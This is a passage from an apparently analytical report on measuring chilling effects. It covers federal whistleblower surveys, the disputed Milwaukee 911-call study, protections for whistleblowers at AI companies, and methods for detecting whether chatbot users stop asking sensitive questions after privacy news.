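| Of known sources, perceived a reprisal or a threat of one | 36.9% | 36.2% |

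Multiplying the first row by the fourth gives the share of all employees who went to an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. That share fell by 43 percent, from 0.99 to 0.57 percent, mostly because fewer people thought they had anything to report. The share of employees who saw something fell by 37 percent, while the share of those observers who went to an inspector general fell by only 9 percent, a change well within the margin of error. Inspectors general who looked only at their own caseloads might instead have suspected that people had become afraid.

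Combining the last two rows in the same way shows that a person who reported wrongdoing in 1992 had about a 20 percent chance of becoming known and then perceiving a reprisal or threat. By 2010 the chance had fallen to about 15 percent, entirely because more people stayed anonymous; those who became known were no less likely to perceive a reprisal or threat.

The survey counted telling a friend, a relative or a co-worker as reporting the activity, so the 65 percent who "reported" in 2010 include people who complained only to friends or family. An evaluator should count a report only if it reached somebody with the power to act on it.

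The answers are also perceptions. Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023) reports that when the Merit Systems Protection Board published later results on banned personnel practices, its newsletter warned that "we cannot use it to state what actually happened". This is a problem for estimating O, but less of one for estimating fear, which depends on what people believe. The board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) gives the share of federal employees who reported seeing or experiencing retaliation for whistleblowing as 8.1 percent in 2010, 14.3 percent in 2016 and 6.5 percent in 2021. The first two surveys alone would have suggested that the problem was getting worse.

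The survey also missed people who had left government. Of the roughly 400 respondents who perceived a reprisal or threat in 2010, nearly 9 percent said they had lost their jobs over it. The board found this odd because the survey went only to current employees, so these respondents must have got their jobs back or found new ones in government. Those who did not return may have had the worst experiences.

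#### How much the wording matters

Two recent surveys of employees give very different reporting rates. Gallup surveyed 21,543 American employees in May 2024 (Kemp, *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved*). Twenty-three percent had first-hand knowledge of unethical behaviour at work in the past year, and 43 percent of those had reported it. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023) covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 65 percent had observed misconduct and 72 percent of those had reported it.

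Some of the difference must come from the countries, but the questions probably matter more. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative based its figure on a list of 26 specific kinds of misconduct. Such a list reminds people of things they had forgotten or had not thought of as unethical, and someone who ticks five items has had five chances to report one. So neither 43 nor 72 percent is a benchmark for a company's own rate. A company can only compare its own answers over time, and only if it keeps the questions the same. The initiative's reporting rate was four points higher than in 2020, but its earlier reports had focused on 10 countries, so the extra 32 may account for the rise.

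#### Fear and futility

Gallup also asked why people had kept quiet. The most common reason, at 22 percent, was that they thought nobody would act on the report. Another 20 percent feared retaliation, and 9 percent had reported something before and regretted it.

Only the second group fits the definition of a chilling effect. By these figures, about 11 percent of everyone who saw unethical behaviour stayed silent out of fear, so removing the fear would have raised the reporting rate from 43 to about 54 percent. That would be a big improvement, but nearly half of the observers would still have stayed silent. Making reporting more anonymous will not help much if staff think their reports will be ignored.

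The 2010 federal survey had similar results. Respondents said that whether the agency would act mattered more to them than any fear of the consequences. When asked what would be important in deciding whether to report, 97 percent said a danger to people's lives and only 16 percent said a cash award. These answers were hypothetical. Gallup's respondents were explaining why they had actually stayed silent, which is better evidence, but even they may have found it easier to write "nothing would have happened" than "I was scared".

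### Audits and planted incidents

An independent audit avoids relying on what staff remember or admit. Imagine that auditors check a random sample of a company's safety records and find 40 cases in which somebody skipped a required test. Staff had reported 10 of the 40, so the reporting rate is about 25 percent. If the company received 30 such reports in total, the number of skipped tests is roughly

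$$\hat{N} = \frac{30}{10/40} = 120$$

Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that auditors are as likely to find an unreported case as a reported one. If staff and auditors both pick up mainly the blatant cases, the estimated rate will be too high and the estimated total too low. An audit also counts cases that no employee noticed, which pushes the estimated rate below r. The method works only for wrongdoing that leaves a trace, such as a skipped test, so it would miss a threat made in a corridor.

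An evaluator who plants the incidents knows O exactly. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and count how many people report them. They could do the same with a test file in which a safety check is visibly missing. Staff should agree beforehand to such tests at some point in the year, the file should not implicate a real colleague, and the company should explain afterwards. Asking for consent will probably make the measured rate too high, because people who suspect a test have little to fear from reporting it. Comparing offices with and without a new monitoring system is more trustworthy than the rate itself, provided that staff in both are equally likely to suspect a test.

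Detecting a fall in the reporting rate from 50 to 40 percent with 80 percent power takes nearly 400 planted incidents in each group. An evaluator could easily send that many phishing emails, but planting that many forged safety files would be wildly impractical. Phishing is also the less useful test, since few people are afraid to report a stranger's email. It measures whether staff are paying attention, not whether they would report their boss, which is what the evaluator wants to know. Too many tests could also do harm if an employee who sees a real fault assumes it is another drill.

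### Emergency calls in Milwaukee

The longest argument over a missing denominator concerns calls to the police. In October 2004, off-duty police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, outside a party. The *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* broke the story on February 6, 2005, with a front-page photograph of his swollen face. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) asked in *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* whether residents then stopped calling 911 to report crimes.

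They counted weekly 911 calls in 596 neighbourhoods from March 2004 to December 2005 and fitted an interrupted time series, with a straight line before the story and a curve after it to allow for an effect that faded. Calls fell gradually below the projected line in the weeks after the story appeared and stayed there for more than a year. People made roughly 110,000 calls, about 22,200 fewer than projected, so about one in six expected calls was missing. Black neighbourhoods accounted for 56 percent of the shortfall. Calls about car accidents, which have little to do with trusting the police, rose in the same period, so a general fall in the use of 911 does not explain the result.

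As Mikdash and Zaiour (2023) point out, the number of 911 calls depends on both the amount of crime and the share of it that people report. To account for the amount of crime, Desmond and his co-authors included each neighbourhood's recorded crime in the regression as a stand-in for O. But the police learn about many crimes from 911 calls, so when people stop calling, recorded crime falls too, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect. Desmond and his co-authors argue that this makes their estimate conservative, which is right if only the callers' behaviour changed. If officers also patrolled or recorded crimes differently after the scandal, the estimate could be too high or too low.

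Homicide is a better check because the police find out about nearly all of it. Milwaukee had 87 homicides from March to August 2005, 32 percent more than in the same months of other years. If other crime also rose, people were making fewer calls when they had more to report. But 87 is a small number of cases, and homicide can rise without a rise in other crimes such as burglary.

#### The final week

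Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, reanalysed the data and found that the result depends on one extreme week, the 47th after the story and the last in the series. Like the Hamas article in Penney's data, this outlier has unusual influence, here because it comes at the end. The model fits a curve, which bends towards the outlier and so also changes the fitted number of calls in earlier months. Without that week, the same model shows no significant effect on total calls or on calls about violent crime.

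Zoorob also tried methods that rely less on distant weeks, including an event study, and found no decline in Black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the city as a whole. A plot of the raw counts shows that calls held steady around the date of the story.

Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020), in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, thanked Zoorob for spotting the outlier and removed it. They also added each week's average temperature to the model. Crime and calls are both lowest in February, they wrote, and as the weather warmed in 2005, recorded crime rose while calls stayed fairly flat. The steady calls in the plot would then mean that the reporting rate was falling. The revised model again shows a significant decline in calls, which ends a few months after the story.

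This matches their original findings on the direction of the effect but not on how long it lasted, although they call it highly consistent. The estimate of 22,200 missing calls was based on a gap of more than a year, so if calls recovered within a few months, the loss was probably much smaller. Quoting the original figure without mentioning this would be misleading.

The temperature adjustment is sensible, but Desmond's team added it after learning that their first model failed when the outlier was excluded. The data also cover only one January and one February, and the story broke on February 6, so they cannot show how calls normally change at the end of winter. The team had call records through 2010. Comparing calls per recorded crime from January to March of each year would show whether 2005 was unusual, though two other police violence stories in the winter of 2006–07 would complicate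 the comparison.

The dispute remains open. Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2024), in *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence*, still described the Milwaukee findings as conflicting. A short dip in the reporting rate is plausible, but the evidence for a year-long collapse has not held up. Even if there was a dip, fear might not have caused it. In a survey that Desmond and colleagues cite, 93 percent of Black respondents said they would report a burglary to the police, but only 35 percent expected the police to take them seriously. Someone who doesn't expect to be taken seriously might stop calling because it seems futile.

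#### Counting gunshots instead

Ang and colleagues measured crime without relying on callers, using microphones that many American cities have installed to detect and locate gunfire. In 13 of these cities, detected gunshots more than doubled in the weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, while 911 calls fell by nearly a quarter. Calls per gunshot fell by more than half, which Ang and colleagues describe as an equivalent drop in crime reporting.

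That description goes too far, because most 911 calls have nothing to do with gunfire. The data for 2020 contain 12.1 million calls and 55,523 gunshots, or about 218 calls per shot. When gunfire doubles, people don't make twice as many calls about burglaries and loud parties, so the number of calls per shot would have fallen by nearly half even if everyone had remained just as willing to call. The drop of nearly a quarter in total calls is better evidence that people became less willing to call, although the pandemic and the protests also changed what there was to report.

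A fairer measure is the number of calls about gunfire per gunshot. Ang and colleagues report that gunfire calls rose for about four weeks after the murder and then began a lasting decline. City Journal objects that the ratio of these calls to gunshots did not fall below its earlier level until July, which is late for a reaction to a murder in May. It also points out that call records often include calls from officers to their own dispatchers. The second objection is weaker, because the results held when Ang and colleagues excluded the calls most likely to have come from police.

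Their best evidence about motive comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey. People who became victims of crime after the murder were more likely than earlier victims of similar crimes to say they had not reported the crime because they mistrusted the police or feared harassment.

To avoid the mismatch in this study, an evaluator needs to divide reports of harassment by the number of incidents of harassment, and reports of safety faults by the number of safety faults. A company that divided all its complaints by the number of safety faults would repeat the error with the gunshots.

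### Scanning messages at work

No published study appears to measure whether AI monitoring of workplace messages changes how often staff complain, take part in union activity or report wrongdoing internally. The experiments by Raveendhran and Fast come closest, but they measured whether people accept tracking. Any claim that this monitoring does or doesn't silence staff is therefore a guess for now.

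Comparing the number of complaints before and after a scanner is introduced would not show how many it suppressed, because the scanner can change both how much wrongdoing people see and how often they report it. Suppose that staff bully each other less in writing because they know about the tool, so the number of people who see wrongdoing falls from 200 to 150. The reporting rate also falls, from 50 to 40 percent, because people are afraid to put a complaint in a message. Reports drop from 100 to 60. At the old rate, 150 observers would have made 75 reports, so the tool suppressed 15 reports, and the other 25 disappeared because it deterred some misconduct. The company would be wrong to credit the tool with a 40 percent fall in misconduct, and a union would be wrong to accuse it of silencing 40 people.

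The tool might also flag a threatening message before anyone complains about it. The victim then has no need to report it, so the number of reports falls for a third reason unrelated to fear. A study should therefore record which cases the company had already found without a complaint, and count reports made through every channel, including spoken ones.

A large employer could run the study by switching the scanner on in a random half of its offices. Before the start and again a year later, staff in every office would report what they had seen, whether they had told anyone who could act on it, and how they had told them. An outside body should collect the answers on a system outside the employer's control, since people who worry about the scanner will expect it to read the survey too. The offices without the scanner would need a separate messaging service, or their staff would also fear being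 scanned.

In the United States, union activity leaves an outside record when a union petitions the National Labor Relations Board for an election. But most workplaces never have a petition, and organisers usually talk to colleagues for months before filing one. Fear would deter organising mostly during those months. The evaluator could ask staff whether they had discussed pay or a union with a colleague in the past month, and whether they had done so on the company's system. Asking both would help distinguish conversations that moved off the system from those that stopped.

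### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Staff at AI companies may also withhold complaints. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the terms. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use his story to argue for a federal law in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

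In the earlier inequality, H was almost $2 million, and Kokotajlo knew the penalty because it was set by contract. Few people would speak up if it cost them that much. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

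Thirteen signatures show that some people had concerns they felt unable to voice, but not how common this was. Nobody knows how many colleagues kept similar concerns quiet, or how many signed an exit agreement but had nothing critical to say anyway. The signatories are also the people who overcame their fear, at least enough to sign.

A single dismissal can silence other employees, whatever the reason for it. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues cannot tell who is right, but some will now think retaliation is more likely if they raise concerns themselves.

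#### What the law covers

Ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the risks that the letter's signatories feared were not illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks at developers of the most advanced models if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not protect every employee who might discover a problem, so a survey should ask people whether they think it covers them.

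The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can use it to report without going through their employer, which removes one reason for silence, but only for those who have heard of the channel and trust its encryption.

The United States has no equivalent federal law yet. Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025. It would protect staff who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Employees who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, lists no action on the bill since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass the federal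 proposals.

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a statement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, says that restrictive agreements at AI companies discourage disclosures to the government. This is very likely true, given what Kokotajlo stood to lose, but the statement doesn't estimate how many disclosures the agreements prevent. If the bill passes and reports increase, the increase will not show that AI companies have become more dangerous, for the same reason that the hotline's 120 reports did not show that conduct had got worse.

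#### A handful of reports

No published survey of staff across the leading AI companies seems to cover both what they observed and what share of it they reported, and the companies do not seem to publish regular counts of internal safety reports. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an annual summary of whistleblower reports from 2027. These summaries will show whether anyone uses the new protection, but not how many problems staff observed.

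The counts will also be small. Suppose an AI company gets an average of eight serious safety reports a year, each arriving independently. By chance, it will get four or fewer in about one year in ten. If a new monitoring system halved the average to four, a study would need about six years of data before the change and six after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall. Over those 12 years, the company's staff, products and management would change so much that nobody could attribute the fall to the system. Even a year with no reports is compatible with an average of three.

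Pooling reports from several companies makes a fall easier to detect. Ten companies with eight reports each per year would have 80 in total, and a fall to 40 would be obvious within a year. But fewer than ten companies are building the most advanced models, and a scandal that frightens staff at one may frighten staff at all of them.

Most of the evidence therefore has to come from anonymous surveys, although the number of useful responses shrinks quickly there too. If 600 of a company's 1,000 employees answer and 15 percent of them have seen something worrying, only 90 people can say whether they reported it. Treated as a sample, those 90 give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. A list experiment would not work with so few people, so the survey should ask directly and protect respondents by other means. In a team of 12, a job title and a description of the problem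 are enough to identify the respondent. An outside body should run the survey, ask for broad categories rather than details, and publish nothing about groups smaller than about ten.

Exit interviews reach people who no longer have a promotion to lose, and the Merit Systems Protection Board suggests exit surveys to federal agencies for a similar purpose. The interviewer could ask whether the person ever had a safety concern they decided not to raise, what it was about, and what stopped them. People who leave are probably unhappier than those who stay, so if 5 out of 50 describe such a concern, the company should investigate those five but not assume that 10 percent of its staff have one. The interview has to take place before the person signs any severance agreement, or under a written promise that nothing in the agreement applies to it, because someone who could lose $2 million by speaking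 up will otherwise say that everything was fine.

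## Detecting avoided questions to AI chatbots

An employer can plant a faulty file and count how many people report it, but evaluators have no similar way to give chatbot users a question and see whether they type it. The company that runs the chatbot does have a record of nearly everything people ask. Several news stories since May 2025 might have frightened users, so evaluators could use those records to check whether people stopped asking certain questions after each story appeared.

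### News that could have frightened users

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for copyright infringement. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but now it had to keep those chats, along with Temporary Chat conversations, which normally disappear once the user closes them.

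Most users learned of the May 13 order only later. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that OpenAI waited more than three weeks to notify them, which it did on June 5 in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). If an analyst dated the event to May 13, the period after it would include three weeks when few people knew about the order, which would make any effect look smaller. Dating it to June 5 is also a problem, because OpenAI (2025) told the court on June 3 that members of the public had already voiced concern. It is safer to leave out the weeks between May 13 and June 5.

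If the preservation order frightened people out of asking sensitive questions, they should have started asking them again when it ended. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), dated October 9, ended OpenAI's duty to keep new chats as of September 26, and OpenAI told users on October 22. But on November 10, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that the judge had ordered the company to give the newspapers 20 million anonymised logs. Users therefore had less than three weeks to resume asking sensitive questions before the next alarming headline.

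The second event was OpenAI's own statement on August 26, 2025. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that human reviewers look at chats in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and may refer imminent threats to the police. It added that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases. That week, Noor Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were incensed. The timing complicates a study because OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default model that month and students were about to return to school.

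*The Washington Post* published a review on August 27, 2026, that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. International Business Times' *ChatGPT Chats May Not Stay Private* (2026) repeated the count the same day. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes one case, in which a teenager had sued social media companies over addiction. The defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a question about what his father had meant by a remark about a settlement.

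TechSpot also reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so this was about one account in ten million. Police and lawyers can also get chats from a user's phone or through a lawsuit, so the full risk is higher, though still small for most people. But whether a person asks depends on how large she believes the risk is, and someone who has just read about the teenager may think it is much larger than it is.

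The fourth event is the arrest in Florida of a woman who allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on September 26, 2026 that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office (Constantin, 2026, *You are never truly anonymous*). Investigators wrote that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged the chat and that a human team had reported it to the police. Prosecutors filed a felony charge on September 30, the day a local television station first reported the arrest. National coverage, such as *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), followed on October 5, so an analyst should use separate dates for Florida and the rest of the country. A version of Anthropic's privacy policy had also taken effect on September 10, and some users may have reacted to that instead.

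Stopping people from making threats is deterrence. But the woman reportedly said she used AI like a "diary", and other people who do the same may now leave out angry or despairing thoughts that they would never act on. A study of the arrest's effects would therefore need to separate threats from lawful talk about anger, and a filter for key phrases may not separate them well.

In its June 2025 filing, OpenAI argued that users "feel more free to use ChatGPT" when they control which conversations the company keeps. OpenAI could test this better than anyone, but it cited only a declaration and gave no usage figures. It also had an obvious reason to make the argument, since it wanted the court to cancel the order.

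### Growth can hide a loss

The obvious check is whether people asked fewer questions after the news. In a growing service this can fail badly. Imagine that a chatbot normally gains 6 percent more questions each month, and that in the month after an alarming story it gains only 2 percent. Use has gone up, but it is lower than it would have been:

$$\text{Shortfall} = 1 - \frac{1 + 0.02}{1 + 0.06} \approx 0.038$$

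If there were a million questions the month before, the company expected 1,060,000 and got 1,020,000. About 4 percent of the expected questions are missing, but a chart of total use wouldn't show the shortfall.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the growth forecast. The shortfall is 1.9 percent if the right forecast was 4 percent, and 5.6 percent if it was 8 percent. Chatbot growth is hard to forecast this precisely. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. The share using ChatGPT each month rose from 4.6 percent to a peak of about 7.9 percent. Some of the growth came in bursts. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account, and the households that gained access used ChatGPT more afterwards.

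Growth also changes the mix of users. New users may ask more about cooking and less about the law, which would lower the share of sensitive questions even if nobody was afraid. Following a fixed set of accounts avoids this problem, but it leaves out people who didn't join because of the news. Accounts can also disappear because of bans. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that when the company bans someone for violence, it may also ban that person's other accounts. A ban removes the user's later questions from the data, although the user didn't choose to stop asking them.

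### What to compare instead

#### Topic shares

Dividing sensitive questions by all questions removes most of the effect of growth, but the share also falls when something adds ordinary questions. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 weekly questions are sensitive, a share of 2 percent. If a new coding feature brings in 5,000 more questions, the share drops to 1.9 percent, a relative fall of nearly 5 percent that an evaluator could easily mistake for a sign of fear. Dividing by the number of questions on similar but milder topics is safer. For example, questions about abortion law could be compared with questions about antenatal classes, since a coding feature would affect neither.

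#### Account types

The preservation order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts but not Enterprise accounts, for large organisations, or Edu accounts, for universities. Comparing Free with Enterprise would be a poor test because people rarely ask their employer's chatbot about abortion. Team and Enterprise are easier to compare because people use both at work. But administrators decide how long to keep Enterprise chats, while Team users decide for themselves, so Enterprise users may have been more careful even before the order. Many people also don't know which type of account they have, so some exempt users may hold back because they think the order applies to them.

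#### Countries

The order initially applied everywhere, so no country could serve as an unaffected comparison group in June 2025. Under the October agreement, OpenAI stopped keeping deleted chats from that summer for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but still kept them for users elsewhere, such as Canada. This difference probably had little effect on behaviour, because it concerned old chats and few people would have read about it. The Florida arrest allows a better comparison, between American users and English speakers abroad, although difference-in-differences would miss any fear the two groups share.

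#### Private modes

A rise in Temporary Chat use after an alarming story would suggest that people are worried but still asking their questions. An evaluator who leaves this mode out of the totals would wrongly count the switch as a loss. The totals should also include chats from people who use ChatGPT without logging in. The 2025 order covered Temporary Chat too, so people who switched because of the order gained no protection, and their switch shows what they believed would protect them.

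### Traces of hesitation in a provider's logs

A company can also look for signs that individual users held back, the most direct being text they type but never send. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (2013), Das and Kramer recorded each time any of 3.9 million users typed at least five characters into a post or comment box and published nothing within ten minutes. Over 17 days, 71 percent of the users did this at least once. The researchers did not log what the text said.

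That figure is too high to measure fear, because people also abandon comments when they are interrupted or decide the comment is dull. For a chatbot, it would be more useful to measure how the amount of abandoned text changes after an event, preferably by topic. But to know the topic, the company would have to read words that the user had decided not to send it. Even then, the measure would miss the patient described at the beginning, who closed the window without typing anything.

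Another possible sign is a user leaving after the chatbot refuses a question or displays a warning. The user may have been frightened or annoyed, or may have gone to a chatbot that would answer. If the company varies the message at random and people leave more often after a warning that mentions the police than after a plain refusal, the difference is due to the mention of the police. This comparison doesn't show whether they found their answer elsewhere, and it leaves out everyone who expected the warning and never asked.

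A user who deletes a chat did ask the question but later wanted the record gone. In an order of May 16, 2025, Judge Wang imagined someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the *Times*'s paywall, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete everything. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had no evidence that people deleted chats for this reason. The possibility matters to an evaluator even without such evidence, because deletions can distort the baseline.

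Suppose users ask 2,000 sensitive questions in the week before a news story and 1,900 in the week after, a fall of 5 percent. The story also leads people to delete a tenth of the earlier chats. An analyst who later counts the remaining chats finds 1,800 before and 1,900 after, so the chilling effect looks like a rise of nearly 6 percent. The company can prevent this by counting each week's topics as the questions arrive and keeping the totals, even if it doesn't keep the chats.

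A tool like Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, can count conversations by topic. Clio uses a language model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries and gives each group a title that omits private details. Staff can follow broad topics without reading people's chats, and they see only groups above a minimum size.

Clio is designed to find out what people use a chatbot for, so it needs some changes to measure avoidance. An evaluator should fix the topics and apply the same classifier throughout, because a topic's boundaries may move from month to month if Clio forms new groups each time. Clio's minimum group size protects privacy but can hide the topics people are most afraid to ask about, particularly if fear makes a small group even smaller. Counts for rare topics are also noisy. In a sample of a million conversations, a topic with a 2 percent share has about 20,000,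 which is plenty to track, but a topic with a 0.01 percent share has about 100, and chance alone could move that count by 20 percent.

Frightened users may also ask more vaguely, as some did in the interviews and surveys described earlier. "What are the abortion laws in different states?" could come from a student or from a patient who used to ask about her own case. Vaguer wording would not change the number of questions on the topic, so the evaluator should also track how many contain personal details, such as an age, a date or a symptom.

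### What outsiders can see

Researchers without access to a company's logs can buy data from a panel of households that let a market research firm record their browsing. Shi and colleagues used Comscore's panel, which had between 168,000 and 238,000 active American households a month. Their data cover the preservation order and about eight weeks after OpenAI told users about it. They studied how ChatGPT affects traffic to other websites, but the same records could also be used to study whether people were afraid.

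The panel records which pages people loaded, but not what they typed into ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues grouped page loads into sessions, starting a new session when more than an hour passed between loads, and inferred what the person was doing from the websites visited in the 15 minutes before and after. An evaluator could check whether sessions close to visits to medical or legal websites became rarer after June 5. This measure is crude because a session close to a medical site visit may be about a recipe. If 8 percent of the panel uses ChatGPT, there are about 13,000 to 19,000 such households, and only a few would have a session close to a medical or legal site visit in a given week.

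A panel's main advantage is that it follows people after they leave the chatbot. If the same households began using Google or another chatbot more, the evaluator could count some of the loss as displacement. But people often move between these services for other reasons. Households' use of conventional search engines rose briefly when they adopted ChatGPT, but 20 to 30 weeks later it was about 39 percent below its earlier average. A small shift due to fear would be hard to detect among changes that large. The panel also covers only desktop computers, and people who worry a great deal about surveillance are unlikely to join it.

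Counting Reddit posts about a privacy story is easier but much less informative, because the count measures attention. One angry user can write 20 comments, a frightened user may write none, and someone who announces that he has stopped using ChatGPT may be back the next day. Reddit is more useful for estimating when people learned of an event. If posts about the preservation order surged in the last week of May, that would suggest many people knew before OpenAI's notice. The posts can also help in writing a survey, since they show what people think the company does with their chats.

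### A model from Google Search

*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) studies crime deterrence, using methods close to what a chatbot evaluator needs. Google has shown a warning above the results of searches for this material since 2013. On February 12, 2025, it changed the wording in several countries. The old message mainly told people how to report illegal material, while the new one stressed the consequences of looking for it and offered confidential help.

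The study compared nine countries that got the new message with five that had no warning: Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. It used a random sample of just over a million sessions that contained at least one such search, and checked whether the user made another in the same session. Compared with the old message, the new one reduced the share who did by 3.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0).

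The comparison countries resemble the others in internet access, reliance on Google and laws against the material. Using only European countries gave a larger fall, of 5.6 points. Comparing languages within the same country, such as Spanish and English in the United States, also seemed plausible, but the researchers rightly abandoned this check because the two sets of users were already following different trends.

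The main comparison passed its test for parallel trends, but the test used only about three weeks of data from before the change, which would reveal only a large difference in trend. The researchers had so little data because Google keeps such detailed records for only 90 days, and they did not settle on the comparison countries until April 17, more than two months after the launch. A chatbot company could avoid this problem simply by choosing its comparison groups before it changes anything.

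News also distorted the results. In March 2025, Danish police arrested a former politician over abuse material, and many people apparently made a single search about the story. Their sessions looked like those of people who had stopped after one search, so the comparison countries appeared to improve and the measured effect of the message shrank for two weeks. With only five comparison countries, a story in one can noticeably change the result for the whole group.

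Deterrence is hard to count in the Danish searches because Google's classifier includes some people who are reading the news, and others who may be victims or worried relatives. If the new message made them stop too, part of the 3.8 points is a chilling effect. The study does not separate this effect from deterrence, but an evaluator of a chatbot would have to.

Umbach and colleagues could observe only one session at a time. Someone who stopped after the warning may have come back the next day, and the logs look the same whether a person gave up or switched from Google to the Tor browser. The sample also included only people who had made at least one search, so it would miss anyone who had been scared off by the warning the week before and never started a new session. This gap is minor when studying whether people stop searching, but it would ruin a study of whether they ask in the first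 place. The researchers recommend that companies test such messages with a randomised trial.

### A worked design

A chatbot company could run that trial on its own privacy notice. It would randomly divide accounts into three groups:

1. The first gets no new notice, and the company erases deleted chats after 30 days, as before.
2. The second has the same retention period but sees a short, true notice explaining it and saying that courts and police can sometimes obtain chats.
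3. The third sees a notice with the same warning about courts and police, but the company erases its deleted chats at once and says so.

The difference between the first two groups shows the effect of reminding people about the record. The difference between the last two shows how much it helps to delete the record sooner. No group gets faster deletion without being told, because users can't respond to a change they don't know about. The third notice would have to include a warning that a court could overrule the promise, as happened in May 2025.

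Before the trial, the company would choose its sensitive and comparison topics using ratings from users outside the trial, then fix and publish the topics and the classifier version. It should also test whether the classifier still assigns a question to the same topic when a user words it more cautiously, for example by adding "a friend wants to know".

The main outcome would be the share of accounts that ask at least one sensitive question in the next four weeks, in any mode. Accounts that ask nothing must stay in the calculation, since otherwise people who left out of fear would disappear from the results. Because chance decides who sees which notice, the company needs no growth forecast. These invented results show how to read the trial:

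| Group | Asked a sensitive question | Asked a comparison question |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Notice, deletion after 30 days | 9.5% | 29.9% |
| Notice, immediate deletion | 9.9% | 30.0% |

The notice stopped one in twenty of the people who would have asked a sensitive question, and immediate deletion reversed most of that drop. The number of questions on milder topics barely changed, so people were not simply leaving because the notice annoyed them. If those questions had also fallen by a twentieth, irritation would be a better explanation than fear of being recorded, although some users might have become nervous about the chatbot as a whole.

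An outside body would then survey a random sample from every group, including people who had stopped using the service. It would ask them about one recent question they decided not to ask the chatbot, and what they did instead. The logs can show that 0.5 percent of accounts did not ask, and the survey can help show how many went to a doctor, a search engine or nobody. The survey is poorly suited to comparing the groups, because detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent in people who held back takes about 3,800 answers from each group.

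Like the earlier experiments with reminders, the trial cannot detect questions that people had already stopped asking. The company should not show the notice to anyone discussing an emergency.

### How many weeks and how many accounts

A company that did not run a trial would have to look for a fall in the weekly figures. Suppose that a topic makes up 2 percent of questions and that its share varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. A 5 percent relative fall would take it from 2.0 to 1.9 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of weeks needed on each side is

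$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.1^2}{0.1^2} \approx 16$$

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the fall to be detected. Because δ is squared, smaller effects quickly become impractical:

| Relative fall in the topic's share | Independent weeks needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 |
| 5% | 16 |
| 2.5% | 63 |
| 1% | 392 |

These figures assume that the weeks are independent and that the share has no trend. If half of each week's deviation carries over to the next, the number of weeks needed rises from 16 to about 47. Fitting a separate line on each side, as in an interrupted time series analysis, takes roughly four times as many weeks as comparing two averages, or about 63 on each side even if the weeks are independent. It takes more because the estimated jump depends on the ends of the lines, where the estimates are least certain.

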